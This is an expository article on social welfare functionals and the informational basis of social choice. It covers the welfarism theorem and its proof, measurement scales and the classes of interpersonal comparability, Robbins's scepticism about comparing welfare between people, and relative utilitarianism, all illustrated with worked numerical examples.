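# Social welfare functions and the informational basis of aggregation

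## From individual welfare to a social ranking

A social welfare function is a formula that ranks the possible outcomes for a group of people by how well each member fares in them. Abram Bergson and Paul Samuelson developed the idea in welfare economics in the 1930s and 1940s. It is also central to social choice theory, the study of how to derive one collective judgement from many individual ones, which Kenneth Arrow put on a formal footing in 1951. In 1970 Amartya Sen reopened Arrow's problem by asking what information about people's welfare a ranking rule may use. A rule might use only each person's own order of preference, or it might also use information about who is worse off than whom, or about who gains more from a change. The information a rule may use is its informational basis, and it largely determines which rules are available.

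The problem is hard only when a change helps some people and hurts others. In *Welfarist Control Design*, Hall, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe an electricity grid that cannot carry all the solar power its customers generate, so the operator has to decide whose output to reduce. The operator could minimise the total energy lost, which may mean sharply cutting the output of a few households. It could minimise the largest cut to any household. Or it could maximise the sum of the logarithms of the power it accepts from each household, a rule that never shuts anyone off completely. Engineers have proposed various such rules, often without saying what justifies one over another.

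The social ranking here is a judgment rather than the result of a vote. In *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977) assigned the ranking to "a planner or ethical observer" and set committee decisions aside. A voting body has to take preferences as given and deal with people who misreport them, while an observer can concentrate on how outcomes affect people. A citizen can therefore approve of a voting procedure and still think that a law passed under it made things worse.

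*Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 2002) uses the division of a cake to show how much a voting result can differ from a judgement about social welfare. Three selfish people have an equal claim to the cake, and in every available division the first gets less than a third while the other two split the rest evenly. Majority voting ranks a division higher the less the first person gets, because the other two win every vote. The Borda count, which scores an option by how many others it beats in each voter's ranking, produces the same order. This order may be acceptable as a political outcome, but it is unacceptable as a judgement about which division is best. The three rankings, however, contain no information that the first person is the worst off.

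### Arrow's input and Sen's

Arrow allowed a rule to use only rankings like these. He proved that, with three or more outcomes, no rule can turn every possible combination of individual rankings into a social ranking while respecting unanimous preferences, comparing any two outcomes only by how people rank those two, and letting no individual dictate the result. Sen attributed this impossibility to such rules having too little information about utility, a diagnosis that is now commonplace according to *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* (Roberts 2006).

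According to the 1998 Nobel Prize press release on Sen's award, the older approach had precluded "saying anything worthwhile about inequality". Sen replaced each person's ranking with a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome to represent how well off the person is in it. The number can measure different things. In *Cardinal Welfarism*, Moulin (2002) allows it to be something as modest as the distance from someone's home to a new public facility. In *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice*, Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999) use it to represent the goodness of a whole life, including health, liberty and accomplishment.

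A *profile* is a list of utility functions, one for each person. It is easiest to picture as a table with a row for each outcome and a column for each person. A *social welfare functional* is a rule that takes in a profile and returns an ordering of the outcomes. An *ordering* is a ranking, possibly with ties, that can compare any two outcomes and is transitive: if x ranks no lower than y, and y no lower than z, then x ranks no lower than z. (Arrow's own name for his rule, which took in rankings, was "social welfare function". Economists also use that name for numerical formulas such as the sum of utilities, and the double use has confused a lot of readers.)

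With two people, we can write an outcome as a list of their utilities. In outcome x = (4, 16), the first person has utility 4 and the second has 16. In outcome y = (9, 9), both have 9. Moving from y to x lowers the first person's utility by 5 and raises the second's by 7.

| Rule | x = (4, 16) | y = (9, 9) | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 20 | 18 | x |
| Product | 64 | 81 | y |
| Minimum | 4 | 9 | y |

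Each rule in the table ranks lists of utilities, and such a ranking is called a *social welfare ordering*. A *social welfare function*, in the sense of a formula, assigns each list a number, with higher numbers for better lists.

A functional can be much less regular than any of these. It could rank (4, 16) above (9, 9) in one profile and below it in another, or favour whichever outcome is the status quo. The welfarism theorem gives the conditions that rule out all such behaviour.

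### The welfarism theorem and its proof

The theorem has three conditions, and the first is *unrestricted domain*: the functional has to return an ordering for every logically possible profile. It must handle the profile above and also the one in which x yields (9, 9) and y yields (4, 16). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), Arrow wanted a condition of this kind because people choose a procedure before they know what the preferences will be. A drawback, as Roberts points out, is that the description of an outcome cannot include the fact that someone has an adequate standard of living, because some profiles would contradict it.

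*Independence of irrelevant alternatives* is the condition that the ranking of two outcomes depends only on the utilities in those two outcomes. In an example from Hall and colleagues, a planner violates this condition by dividing each person's costs by the gap between that person's highest and lowest cost before adding them up. Lower totals are better. With costs of (2, 4) in x, (4, 2) in y and (3, 3) in a third outcome z, both gaps are 2, and x and y tie at 3. If only the costs in z change, to (1, 8), the gaps become 3 and 6. Then x scores 4/3 and y scores 5/3, so x ranks above y, although the costs in x and y are the same as before. Someone who can alter the figures for z can therefore influence the choice between x and y.

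Sen's independence condition is weaker than Arrow's because it lets the social ranking of two outcomes depend on people's utility numbers for those outcomes, not only on how people rank them.

*Pareto indifference* is the condition that two outcomes are ranked equally if every person has the same utility in both. If two bus routes each give both people a utility of 9, the planner has to be indifferent between the routes.

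Suppose there are at least three outcomes and the domain is unrestricted. Then a functional satisfies independence and Pareto indifference if and only if a single social welfare ordering generates its ranking in every profile. The functional ranks any two outcomes the way that ordering ranks their lists of utilities. d'Aspremont and Gevers supplied the core of the result in 1977, and Sen strengthened and named it the same year.

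Their proof works by moving lists from one outcome to another. The hardest case is the one where two outcomes exchange their lists, and it needs a third outcome, v, as a parking space. Here are the five profiles of the argument, with the numbers of the running example in place of their letters:

| Outcome | Profile 1 | Profile 2 | Profile 3 | Profile 4 | Profile 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | (4, 16) | (4, 16) | (9, 9) | (9, 9) | (9, 9) |
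| y | (9, 9) | (9, 9) | (9, 9) | (4, 16) | (4, 16) |
| v | anything | (4, 16) | (4, 16) | (4, 16) | anything |

Suppose the functional ranks x at least as high as y in profile 1.

1. Profile 2 differs only in v, so by independence x is still at least as good as y. But v now has the same list as x, so the two tie by Pareto indifference, and v is at least as good as y.
2. Profile 3 differs from profile 2 only in x, so v is still at least as good as y. Now x and y tie, which makes v at least as good as x.
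3. Profile 4 differs from profile 3 only in y, so v is still at least as good as x. Now y ties with v, which makes y at least as good as x.
4. Profile 5 differs from profile 4 only in v, so y is still at least as good as x.

Each step also holds in reverse, so x with (4, 16) is at least as good as y with (9, 9) exactly when y with (4, 16) is at least as good as x with (9, 9). The ranking therefore doesn't depend on which outcome is labeled x and which is labeled y. Unrestricted domain guarantees that the functional gives a ranking for all five profiles. When the two pairs of outcomes share only one member, or none, a shorter chain of the same kind is enough.

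The resulting ranking of lists is an ordering because, for any three lists, some profile assigns them to three different outcomes. The functional orders those outcomes transitively, and the lists are ranked in the same order. D'Aspremont and Gevers compare the rankings for the various profiles to spokes and the single ordering of lists to the hub.

### What the theorem discards

Pareto indifference and independence exclude different information. With Pareto indifference alone, the planner must judge outcomes by their utility lists within each profile, but could still add utilities in some profiles and look to the worst off in others. Adding independence removes that freedom, because the ranking of two outcomes can then depend only on the utilities in those two outcomes. Suppose the first person could never get above 10 in any outcome, while the second could reach 100. Then 9 is nearly the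 best the first person can get, while 9 and 16 are both rather poor for the second. A planner might well think this relevant to the choice between (4, 16) and (9, 9), but independence forbids using it.

Under Pareto indifference, the social ranking of outcomes depends only on people's welfare. An outcome's name, whether it respects anyone's rights, and how it came about make no difference. Suppose that in one outcome both people reach 9 by keeping an agreement, and in another they reach 9 after the second person broke it. These outcomes rank equally. Moulin calls this "endstate justice", meaning that the process leading to a list of utilities has no ethical content of its own. Whether anyone envies another person's bundle of goods doesn't matter either, since that is a comparison of goods.

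Blackorby and colleagues accept this but argue that it is less severe than it looks, provided utility measures everything of value to the person. Liberty and autonomy then count, but only as parts of a good life, which will not satisfy someone who thinks a right should hold even when violating it leaves everyone just as well off. D’Aspremont and Gevers concede that independence makes functionals poorly suited to discussing rights, and recommend models of games instead. They also observe that the mathematics does not require the numbers to measure utility. An observer who rejects welfarism, the view that outcomes should be ranked only by people's welfare in them, could apply the same theorem to an index of each person's resources or opportunities.

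### Conditions on lists of utilities

Under *weak Pareto*, a list is better if it is higher for everyone, so (5, 17) beats (4, 16). Under *strong Pareto*, a list is also better if at least one person gains and nobody loses, so (4, 17) beats (4, 16). The minimum rule satisfies weak Pareto but not strong Pareto, because it scores both (4, 17) and (4, 16) at 4.

Popular measures of inequality violate even weak Pareto when planners use them as objectives. Hall and colleagues compare costs of (1, 2) with costs of (3, 3). Both people have lower costs in the first case, but the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality, is 1/6 there and 0 in the second. A planner who minimises the index therefore picks the outcome that is worse for both. *A Welfarist Perspective on Fair Generation Curtailment* (2026) contains a similar case in which the index selects an allocation that is worse for one agent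 and better for neither.

*Anonymity* requires that swapping utilities between individuals does not change the ranking, so (4, 16) ties with (16, 4). Hall and colleagues leave it optional because some systems have users with an agreed priority.

Under *separability*, people whose utility is the same in both outcomes have no influence on how the two are ranked. It should not matter whether such a person has a utility of 1 in both outcomes or 100 in both. Some respectable rules violate this condition. One of the Gini-type rules that Blackorby and colleagues list, applied to three people, multiplies the lowest utility by 5, the middle one by 3 and the highest by 1, and then adds the results. It ranks (9, 9, 1) above (4, 20, 1), by 41 to 37. If the third person's utility rises from 1 to 100 in both outcomes, the ranking reverses, with (4, 20, 100) scoring 180 and (9, 9, 100) scoring 172. Moulin's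 argument for separability is partly practical. Without it, the planner has to settle exactly who belongs to the group, including people the decision does not affect, before comparing any outcomes.

*Continuity* rules out sudden jumps in the ranking. If one list is at least as good as another at every step of a converging sequence, it must also be at least as good in the limit. Leximin, which compares the worst-off positions and moves to the second worst only if those tie, violates continuity. It ranks (9, 10) above (8.9, 100), (8.99, 100) and every later list in this sequence, but below the limit, (9, 100).

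Hall and colleagues state the welfarism theorem with weak Pareto and a continuity condition on profiles, which can also replace Pareto indifference. Suppose x and y have the same list of utilities. If we raise everyone's utility in x by a small amount, weak Pareto ranks x above y. As the amount shrinks to zero, continuity implies that x is still at least as good as y. The same argument with y raised shows that y is at least as good as x, so they tie.

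Theorems of this kind are sensitive to the exact continuity condition they assume. In 1980 Roberts announced a version with weak Pareto and a weaker continuity condition. In this version, a formula ranks two lists whenever it gives them different values, but facts other than utility may still break ties. Hammond (1996), in *Roberts' Weak Welfarism Theorem*, found a counterexample and repaired the result by strengthening the continuity condition.

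Continuity also turns an ordering into a formula. Blackorby and colleagues prove that under continuity and weak Pareto, every list is as good as some list in which everyone has the same utility, and that common level can serve as the social welfare function. For (4, 16) the level is 10 under the sum, 8 under the product (the square root of 64) and 4 under the minimum. For (9, 9) it is 9 under all three. Leximin has no such formula and exists only as an ordering. The other three formulas are legitimate only if the utility numbers carry enough information for a planner to add them, multiply them or compare them across people, and an invariance requirement specifies what information they carry.

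## What can be measured and what can be compared

The same temperature can have different numbers on different scales. If it is 10 degrees Celsius in the morning and 20 at noon, the Fahrenheit readings are 50 and 68. The noon figure is double the morning figure only in Celsius, so calling noon "twice as warm" makes no sense. We can still compare temperature differences. A rise from 20 to 40 degrees Celsius is twice as large as a rise from 10 to 20, and the same is true in Fahrenheit (36 degrees against 18).

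Length allows more comparisons than temperature. A plank that is twice as long as another in inches is also twice as long in centimetres, because the conversion multiplies every length by 2.54 and leaves zero unchanged. The hardness of minerals allows fewer comparisons than either. The Mohs scale ranks minerals from 1 (softest) to 10 (hardest), but any other numbers in the same order would work as well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, equal gaps on the scale have no empirical significance.

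*On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens 1946) classifies scales by how we can change their numbers and still use them for everything we used them for before. The psychologist S. S. Stevens wrote it after a British committee had debated for seven years whether human sensation can be measured. On an *ordinal* scale, such as hardness, we can make any change that keeps the order. On a *cardinal* scale (Stevens called this an interval scale), such as Celsius, we can multiply all the numbers by a positive constant and add another constant. On a *ratio* scale, such as length, we can only multiply by a positive constant.

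A statement is meaningful if none of these permitted rewritings changes whether it is true. Permitting more rewritings therefore leaves fewer meaningful statements, and so less information.

Morreau and Weymark (2016), in *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice*, give an example from health surveys. People rate their health as excellent, very good, good, fair or poor, and researchers usually code the answers as 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. Only the order has meaning, so 10, 4, 3, 2 and 1 would be equally valid. A pair of patients in excellent and poor health has a lower average than a pair in very good and good health under the usual coding (3 against 3.5), but a higher average under the other (5.5 against 3.5). Comparing the pairs' average health is therefore meaningless on this scale, although we can still say which pair contains the patient in the worst health.

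### From one scale to several people

The survey example assumes that "good" means the same thing for every patient. We can't make the same assumption about utility, because each person has their own utility function. We therefore have to ask both what kind of scale each function uses and whether different people's scales can be compared.

An *invariance requirement* specifies what can be measured and what can be compared by listing the permitted ways to rewrite a whole profile. If a permitted rewriting turns one profile into another, the social welfare functional must rank the outcomes the same way in both. Roberts describes this as sorting all profiles into groups whose members carry the same information. Larger groups make the requirement more demanding.

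D'Aspremont and Gevers count these groups to show how much difference comparing people makes. With two people, three outcomes and no ties, if the planner knows only how each person ranks the outcomes, there are 6 possible rankings for each person and 36 groups. If the planner also knows who is better off than whom, there are six positions to rank (each person in each outcome) and 720 groups.

Arrow had permitted only the first kind of information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* quotes him as holding that interpersonal comparison of utilities "has no meaning". In a 1957 book on game theory, Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa gave a rule that ranks outcomes from a table of everyone's utilities, and used rewritings of the table to express what the numbers meant. According to Morreau and Weymark, they did not do this systematically. Sen used the method systematically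 in his 1970 book and in papers of 1974 and 1977. D'Aspremont and Gevers set out six invariance requirements in 1977 and showed how the choice among them separates utilitarianism from leximin. Roberts extended the analysis in 1980.

Later, in 1991, Walter Bossert reversed this order by starting with the list of meaningful statements and deriving the rewritings from it. His *Welfarism and information invariance* (2000) studies information requirements without assuming that a class of rewritings can define them.

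### The comparability classes

In the table below, uᵢ is the utility of person i, φ is any increasing function, a is any number and b is any positive number. φ, a and b are the same for everyone unless they have a subscript, which means they may differ from person to person. The examples use the outcomes x = (4, 16) and y = (9, 9).

| Class | Permitted rewriting of uᵢ | Meaningful statements | Example |
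|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal non-comparability | φᵢ(uᵢ) | Which of two outcomes is better for a person | The first person is better off in y than in x |
| Cardinal non-comparability | aᵢ + bᵢuᵢ | How a person's gain compares with that person's other gains | For the first person, going from 4 to 9 is five times the gain of going from 9 to 10 |
| Ordinal level comparability | φ(uᵢ) | Who is better off than whom | In x, the first person is worse off than the second |
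| Cardinal unit comparability | aᵢ + buᵢ | How one person's gain compares with another's gain or loss | From y to x, the second person gains 1.4 times what the first loses |
| Cardinal full comparability | a + buᵢ | Both levels and gains across people | The gap between the two people in x is 2.4 times the first person's loss |
| Ratio scale, separate units | bᵢuᵢ | Proportional changes for each person | From y to x, the first person loses 56% and the second gains 78% |
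| Ratio scale, shared unit | buᵢ | Ratios across people | In x, the second person has four times the utility of the first |

Ordinal level comparability and cardinal unit comparability can't be ranked by how much information they provide, because each allows a comparison that the other rules out. With ordinal level comparability, the planner knows that the first person is worse off in x but can't say whether the second person's gain from y to x outweighs the first person's loss. With cardinal unit comparability, the planner knows that the gain is larger, but there is no fact about which of them is worse off, because we may add 100 to the first person's utilities and nothing to the second's.

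Unit comparability allows comparisons of people's gains in welfare but not of their levels. D'Aspremont and Gevers find it less intuitive than either full comparability or none, and suggest that it suits someone who "wishes to concede as little as possible to interpersonal comparability".

Comparing gains can mean knowing only which of two gains is larger, or also knowing how many times larger it is. D'Aspremont and Gevers give the utilities 1, 2 and 4, which we could replace with 1, 2 and 5. Every comparison of gains comes out the same way, because the step from 2 to the highest utility is larger than the step from 1 to 2 in both cases. But it is twice as large in the first case and three times as large in the second, so no cardinal transformation turns one set into the other. Kaushik Basu showed in 1983 that the distinction disappears when utilities fill an interval densely enough. The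 cardinal classes in the table assume that the ratios of gains are known.

Both ratio scales require a fixed zero. It could be the worst conceivable outcome for each person, or what Roberts calls an independent norm, a level of utility that might help a planner judge whether adding people to the population is an improvement. Ratios are hard to interpret when some utilities are positive and others negative. D'Aspremont and Gevers compare this to computing the ratio of two business units' results when one makes a profit and the other a loss, and they apply the ratio classes only where all utilities have the same sign.

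A ratio scale allows some comparison between people even when each person's utility has a separate unit, because the zero is fixed. We can multiply one person's utilities by 10 and leave everyone else's alone, but a 56% loss remains a 56% loss. A planner can therefore compare it with another person's 78% gain.

### Which verdicts survive a rewriting

The sum of utilities ranks x above y, but the product and the minimum both rank y above x. The next table shows how rewriting the utilities affects these three rankings. The scores for x and y are in brackets, and rankings that differ from those in the first row are in bold.

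| Rewriting | x | y | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (4, 16) | (9, 9) | x (20, 18) | y (64, 81) | y (4, 9) |
| Multiply person 1 by 10 | (40, 16) | (90, 9) | **y** (56, 99) | y (640, 810) | **x** (16, 9) |
| Add 100 to person 1 | (104, 16) | (109, 9) | x (120, 118) | **x** (1,664, 981) | **x** (16, 9) |
| Take everyone's square root | (2, 4) | (3, 3) | **tie** (6, 6) | y (8, 9) | y (2, 3) |
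| Add 100 to both | (104, 116) | (109, 109) | x (220, 218) | **x** (12,064, 11,881) | y (104, 109) |
| Multiply both by 10 | (40, 160) | (90, 90) | x (200, 180) | y (6,400, 8,100) | y (40, 90) |

If rewriting the utilities changes a rule's verdict, the rule depends on information that the rewriting destroys. Multiplying only the first person's utilities by 10 is legitimate if people have separate units, and the sum and the minimum then depend on an arbitrary choice of unit. Adding 100 to the first person's utilities is legitimate under cardinal unit comparability. It makes the first person appear better off than the second in both outcomes, so the minimum is now the second person's utility in each, and the minimum rule picks x.

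A planner who can compare only utility levels can't use the sum, because applying the same increasing function to everyone's utility preserves the comparisons of levels but can change which option has the larger sum. Suppose two people have utilities of 4 and 16 in x, and 9 each in y. Moving from y to x lowers the first person's utility by 5 and raises the second's by 7, so x has the larger sum. After taking square roots, the loss and the gain are both 1, so the sums are equal. With base-2 logarithms instead, the utilities in x become 2 and 4, which add up to 6, while those in y become about 3.17 each and add up to about 6.34, so y has the larger sum.

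Full comparability permits adding 100 to both people's utilities, but doing so can change how the product of their utilities ranks two outcomes, because the same absolute changes become smaller percentages. The product therefore requires a fixed zero, which the ability to compare levels and gains does not provide.

An unchanged verdict proves less, since a different rewriting or a different pair of lists might still cause trouble. To show that a rule is safe for a whole class, we need a general argument, and for these three rules the arguments are short:

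- **Sum, under aᵢ + buᵢ.** Each person's constant aᵢ appears in the totals for both outcomes and cancels when we subtract one total from the other. The difference between the totals is b times what it was, so it keeps its sign.
- **Product, under bᵢuᵢ.** Rewriting multiplies the scores of both outcomes by the same positive number, b₁ times b₂.
- **Minimum, under φ(uᵢ).** A common increasing function keeps all the utilities in order, so the lowest utility in each outcome is still the lowest, and the higher of the two minimums is still the higher. The same reasoning covers leximin.

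Under both ordinal and cardinal non-comparability, a permitted rewriting of the utilities can change the ranking produced by any of the three rules. Ordinal non-comparability permits every rewriting in the table, and cardinal non-comparability permits all of them except the square root. Multiplying the first person's utilities by 10 changes the rankings produced by the sum and the minimum, and adding 100 to them changes the ranking produced by the product.

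### Why cardinal utility does not help without comparisons

Cardinal non-comparability seems to give the planner more information than ordinal non-comparability, and there is a standard way to obtain the extra information. Suppose a person's choices between gambles follow expected utility theory, and she is indifferent between getting y for certain and an even chance of x or z. Then y lies halfway between x and z on her utility scale. The planner learns something about the size of her gains without comparing people.

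Under independence of irrelevant alternatives, the planner can't use information about how one person's gains compare in size. Sen proved this in 1970, and it is the second theorem in the 1977 paper by d'Aspremont and Gevers. Comparing two of a person's gains takes at least three outcomes, such as x, y and z, but independence allows the ranking of x and y to depend only on the utilities in x and y.

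Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, give a short proof. It rests on the fact that a straight line passes through any two points. Taking the square root turns the first person's utilities of 4 and 9 into 2 and 3. The cardinal rewriting 1.2 + 0.2u does exactly the same to those two numbers. For the second person, the square root turns 16 and 9 into 4 and 3, and so does the cardinal rewriting (12 + u)/7. In general, if an increasing function φ takes a person's two utilities u and v to φ(u) and φ(v), the cardinal rewriting with the same effect has

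b = (φ(v) − φ(u)) / (v − u) and a = φ(u) − bu.

The slope b is positive because φ is increasing. If u and v are equal, a constant shift is enough. So whatever increasing function we apply to each person's utilities, some combination of cardinal rewritings has the same effect on the two lists. A ranking of lists that stays the same under every cardinal rewriting must therefore stay the same under every increasing one.

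The two lines in the example have different slopes, 1/5 and 1/7. Cardinal non-comparability permits this because each person's welfare is measured in a separate unit. Under unit or full comparability, the slopes would have to be equal and the proof would fail, which is why cardinal information becomes useful once people share a unit.

Relaxing independence so that a ranking of three outcomes may depend on the utilities in all three does not recover the additional information if there are more than three outcomes. The argument is Julian Blau's, and d'Aspremont and Gevers adapted it to utilities. Suppose two profiles agree on x and y but differ on z and w. A third profile can combine the shared utilities for x and y with the first profile's utilities for z and the second profile's utilities for w. It agrees with the first profile on x, y and z, so x and y must be ranked the same way under both.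 It agrees with the second profile on x, y and w, so the same holds for those two. The ranking of x and y is therefore the same under the first two profiles, as the original independence condition requires.

Sen (1977), in *On Weights and Measures*, treats conditions of this kind as informational constraints because each makes some type of information "inadmissible". An invariance requirement is only one such constraint, so a planner has to consider all the conditions together to know what information remains. A planner who gives up independence can use cardinal information about each person separately. The rule in the previous section that divided each person's costs by the gap between their highest and lowest cost used such information, and it let a change in a third outcome alter the ranking of the other two.

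### Why a movable common origin does not help either

Unit comparability gives people a common unit and separate origins. D'Aspremont and Gevers also examined the reverse, a common origin and separate units, where the permitted rewritings have the form a + bᵢuᵢ. Their first theorem shows that this class is equivalent to cardinal non-comparability, even without independence. The common origin therefore adds no comparability between people, even though we can't shift one person's utilities without shifting everyone's by the same amount.

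We can see why by trying to add 100 to the first person's utilities alone. No single rewriting of this form does it, but two in a row do:

| Step | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (4, 16) | (9, 9) |
| Halve person 1's utility, then add 100 to both | (102, 116) | (104.5, 109) |
| Double person 1's utility, then subtract 100 from both | (104, 16) | (109, 9) |

Each step is permitted, so it must leave the social ranking unchanged. The first and last rows, which differ only in the first person's utilities, must therefore have the same ranking.

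The same method produces any set of separate cardinal rewritings aᵢ + bᵢuᵢ. Let t be a number lower than every aᵢ. The first step replaces each uᵢ with 1 + bᵢuᵢ/(aᵢ − t). The second multiplies each result by aᵢ − t and adds t. Each step uses positive multipliers and adds the same constant for every i (1 in the first step, t in the second), and together they give aᵢ + bᵢuᵢ.

Avinash Dixit noticed a related defect in 1980. Undoing a rewriting of this form gives −a/bᵢ + uᵢ/bᵢ, where the constant differs from person to person. The reverse of a permitted rewriting is therefore not always permitted. It should be, because if one profile carries the same information as another, the second also carries the same information as the first.

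Ratio scales with separate units avoid this problem because their zero is fixed. Multiplying a person's utilities, even repeatedly, never amounts to adding a constant to them. The two ratio classes therefore remain distinct, and under independence the other five classes in the table reduce to four: no comparability (whether ordinal or cardinal), ordinal level comparability, cardinal unit comparability and cardinal full comparability.

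## The view that welfare cannot be compared between people

Gonczarowski and Segev note in *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2026) that mainstream social choice theorists rule out comparing utility between people. A planner who agrees cannot say that one person is worse off than another, or that one person gains more than another loses.

### The case against comparisons

The British economist Robbins (1932) gave this view its classic statement while attacking a popular argument for redistribution. According to that argument, people value an extra pound less the more money they have, so a rich person gets less utility from it than a poor person does, and moving money from rich to poor raises total utility as long as production doesn't suffer. Robbins thought most English economists treated this as an axiom. He accepted that each person values extra pounds less and less, but this only describes how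 one person ranks different uses of money. We can't infer from it how a rich person's satisfaction compares with a poor person's.

Robbins argued that we can test claims about one person's preferences but not comparisons of satisfaction between people. If we disagree about whether A prefers one good to another at certain prices, we can ask A or watch what A buys. If we disagree about whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 than B gets from £2,000, asking won't help, because each may claim to have more. Testing their blood would be "a test of blood, not satisfaction", and A cannot learn by introspection what is going on in B's mind. For purposes such as taxation, we assume that people in similar circumstances get equal satisfaction from equal incomes, but Robbins regarded this as a convention. If a visitor from another civilisation insisted that members of his caste got ten times as much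 satisfaction from a given income as members of a lower caste, we could not refute him, even if we found his view hateful.

The economist William Stanley Jevons had made a similar point in the nineteenth century, in a passage that Levy and Peart (2016) quote at the start of *The Inscrutability of the Mind*. He wrote that one mind might be a thousand times more susceptible than another, and that if the ratio were the same for every feeling, we could never discover it. Multiplying all of one person's utilities by 1,000 changes none of that person's choices, even between gambles, so choices reveal a person's ranking but no unit that two people share. We can check two thermometers against each other by putting them in the same water, but Luce and Raiffa wrote in 1957 that for utility we seem to have no "outside thing" that both people can measure.

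Robbins said that redistribution could still be defended on grounds of convenience or by appeal to ultimate moral standards. In a 1938 comment, *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, he called the practical implications of his differences with the economist Roy Harrod "very slender". He claimed that comparisons of welfare between people are value judgements and have no place in a science. A planner can accept this, since a social ranking is a value judgement anyway. Arrow took the more radical position that the comparisons have no meaning. He also assumed in 1950 that a person's preference ranking completely describes their tastes, which leaves the planner no further facts about welfare to consider.

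Pearce (2021), in *Individual and Social Welfare*, traces this view to logical positivism, the doctrine that only statements we can verify by observation have meaning. He points out that, applied strictly, the doctrine makes it meaningless even to ask whether the subject of an experiment has feelings or merely simulates human behaviour. He also imagines choosing between two outcomes for five kindergarten children. Four prefer x and one prefers y, so x looks better. He then learns that x gives the four children 1,001 toys each instead of 1,000, and that the fifth child has a fatal illness and will be treated only under y. He now prefers y, although no child's ranking has changed.

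A sceptic can answer that Pearce is guessing what the outcomes will be like for each child, and that he is assuming children suffer in roughly similar ways. Pearce agrees that he is guessing, and thinks most social choices rest on guesses. This seems a weak objection to his view, because we can't verify that other people feel anything at all, and hardly anyone treats that as a reason to ignore their suffering.

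In *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (1995), the philosopher Daniel Hausman used the sceptical argument against the theory that people's welfare consists in the satisfaction of their preferences, whether or not they feel satisfied. He argued that if this theory were true, we could not compare people's welfare in a morally acceptable way. Nearly every moral view needs such comparisons, so he rejected the theory.

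### Why only dictatorship is left

Blackorby and Bossert state Sen's 1970 result for a planner who accepts cardinal utilities but no comparisons between people. If a social welfare ordering satisfies weak Pareto and continuity, and stays the same when we change the zero point and unit of each person's utility scale separately, it must be a dictatorship, in which one person's utility alone decides every comparison.

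To prove this for two people, suppose first that (4, 16) and (9, 9) tie. Rewriting the first person's utility u as 1.2u − 0.8 leaves 4 unchanged and turns 9 into 10. Rewriting the second person's utility u as (6u + 16)/7 leaves 16 unchanged and also turns 9 into 10. Cardinal non-comparability permits both rewritings, so (4, 16) must also tie with (10, 10). But then (9, 9) ties with (10, 10), which violates weak Pareto because everyone is better off in (10, 10).

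One of the two lists must therefore be better. Suppose it is (4, 16), which the second person prefers. Rewritings of the same kind can turn this pair of lists into any other pair on which the two people disagree, so the second person's preference decides every disagreement, however much the first person would lose. If (9, 9) is better instead, the first person's preference decides every disagreement. Continuity matters only when the dictator is indifferent, because without it the other person could break the tie.

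If we add anonymity, no ordering satisfies all the conditions. Anonymity requires (4, 16) to tie with (16, 4), but the argument has ruled out ties between lists that the two people rank in opposite orders.

A sceptic can avoid this result by declining to rank outcomes when people disagree. Arrow (1950), in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, described how welfare economists had fallen back on such a standard, under which a state is optimal if nobody can become better off without someone else becoming worse off. He agreed with earlier critics that the standard can't guide policy.

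Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey (2024), in *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis*, defend another way to avoid comparing how strongly people prefer things. For each consumer, they find the payment that would exactly cancel the benefit of a price change (a negative payment if the change hurts), and they judge the change by the median payment. They recommend looking at the median alongside the mean, partly because a few extreme values can dominate the mean. Used alone, however, the median favours any change that benefits more than half the people. If four children each gained a toy and a fifth child lost something, the median would favour the change however large the fifth child's loss.

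### Imagining oneself in another person's place

We can ask an observer whether she would rather be the first person in x or the second person in y, instead of asking each person to rank x and y. Economists call this *extended sympathy*. Two people and two outcomes make four positions, and an observer who ranks all four gives the planner comparisons of welfare levels. *Observable Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Mononen, 2025) describes how John Harsanyi extended this in 1977 to gambles over positions, such as an even chance of being either person in x. If the observer's ranking of these gambles follows expected utility theory, it places all the positions on a single cardinal scale, and we can compare gains as well.

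It is unclear whether the observer should keep her own tastes when she imagines living another person's life. If she keeps them, she finds out how much she would enjoy a monk's life, which may be very little even if the monk loves it. If she takes on the tastes of each person she imagines being, she has to compare the monk's contentment with a gambler's excitement, and it is unclear whose tastes she should use to compare them.

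Observers may also disagree, and the method provides no way to decide which of them is right. Robbins's visitor could use it and still claim that his caste gets ten times the satisfaction. In *Perspectives on interpersonal utility comparisons*, Gandjour (2024) examines more recent models for comparing strengths of preference and concludes that, like one of Harsanyi's, they don't make such comparisons possible. Extended sympathy therefore produces an observer's judgement, which may be well informed, but a sceptic can fairly deny that it is a measurement.

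### Giving everyone the same range

We could also stipulate a common scale on which each person's worst outcome is 0, their best is 1, and the others fall in between according to the person's cardinal utility. We would then add up each outcome's values across people. Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens axiomatized this rule in 1999 under the name *relative utilitarianism*. The original units don't matter, because a cardinal rewriting multiplies each of a person's gains and their whole range by the same factor. The rule therefore uses only information that the sceptics allow, and it has no dictator. Sen's theorem doesn't rule it out because it violates independence of irrelevant alternatives.

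The violation is the one in Hall and colleagues' example, where x has costs (2, 4), y has costs (4, 2), and only the costs of a third outcome, z, change. The table converts these costs to scores from 0 to 1, with higher scores for lower costs, and adds a third case.

| Costs in z | Score of x | Score of y | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | tie |
| (1, 8) | 2/3 + 2/3 = 4/3 | 0 + 1 = 1 | x |
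| (5, 8) | 1 + 2/3 = 5/3 | 1/3 + 1 = 4/3 | x |

The second person always loses 2 in moving from y to x. In the first row this is her whole range, so it counts as a loss of 1. When z would mean a loss of 8 for her, her range is 6, and the loss of 2 counts as only 1/3. The first person's gain shrinks less, from 1 to 2/3, so x wins.

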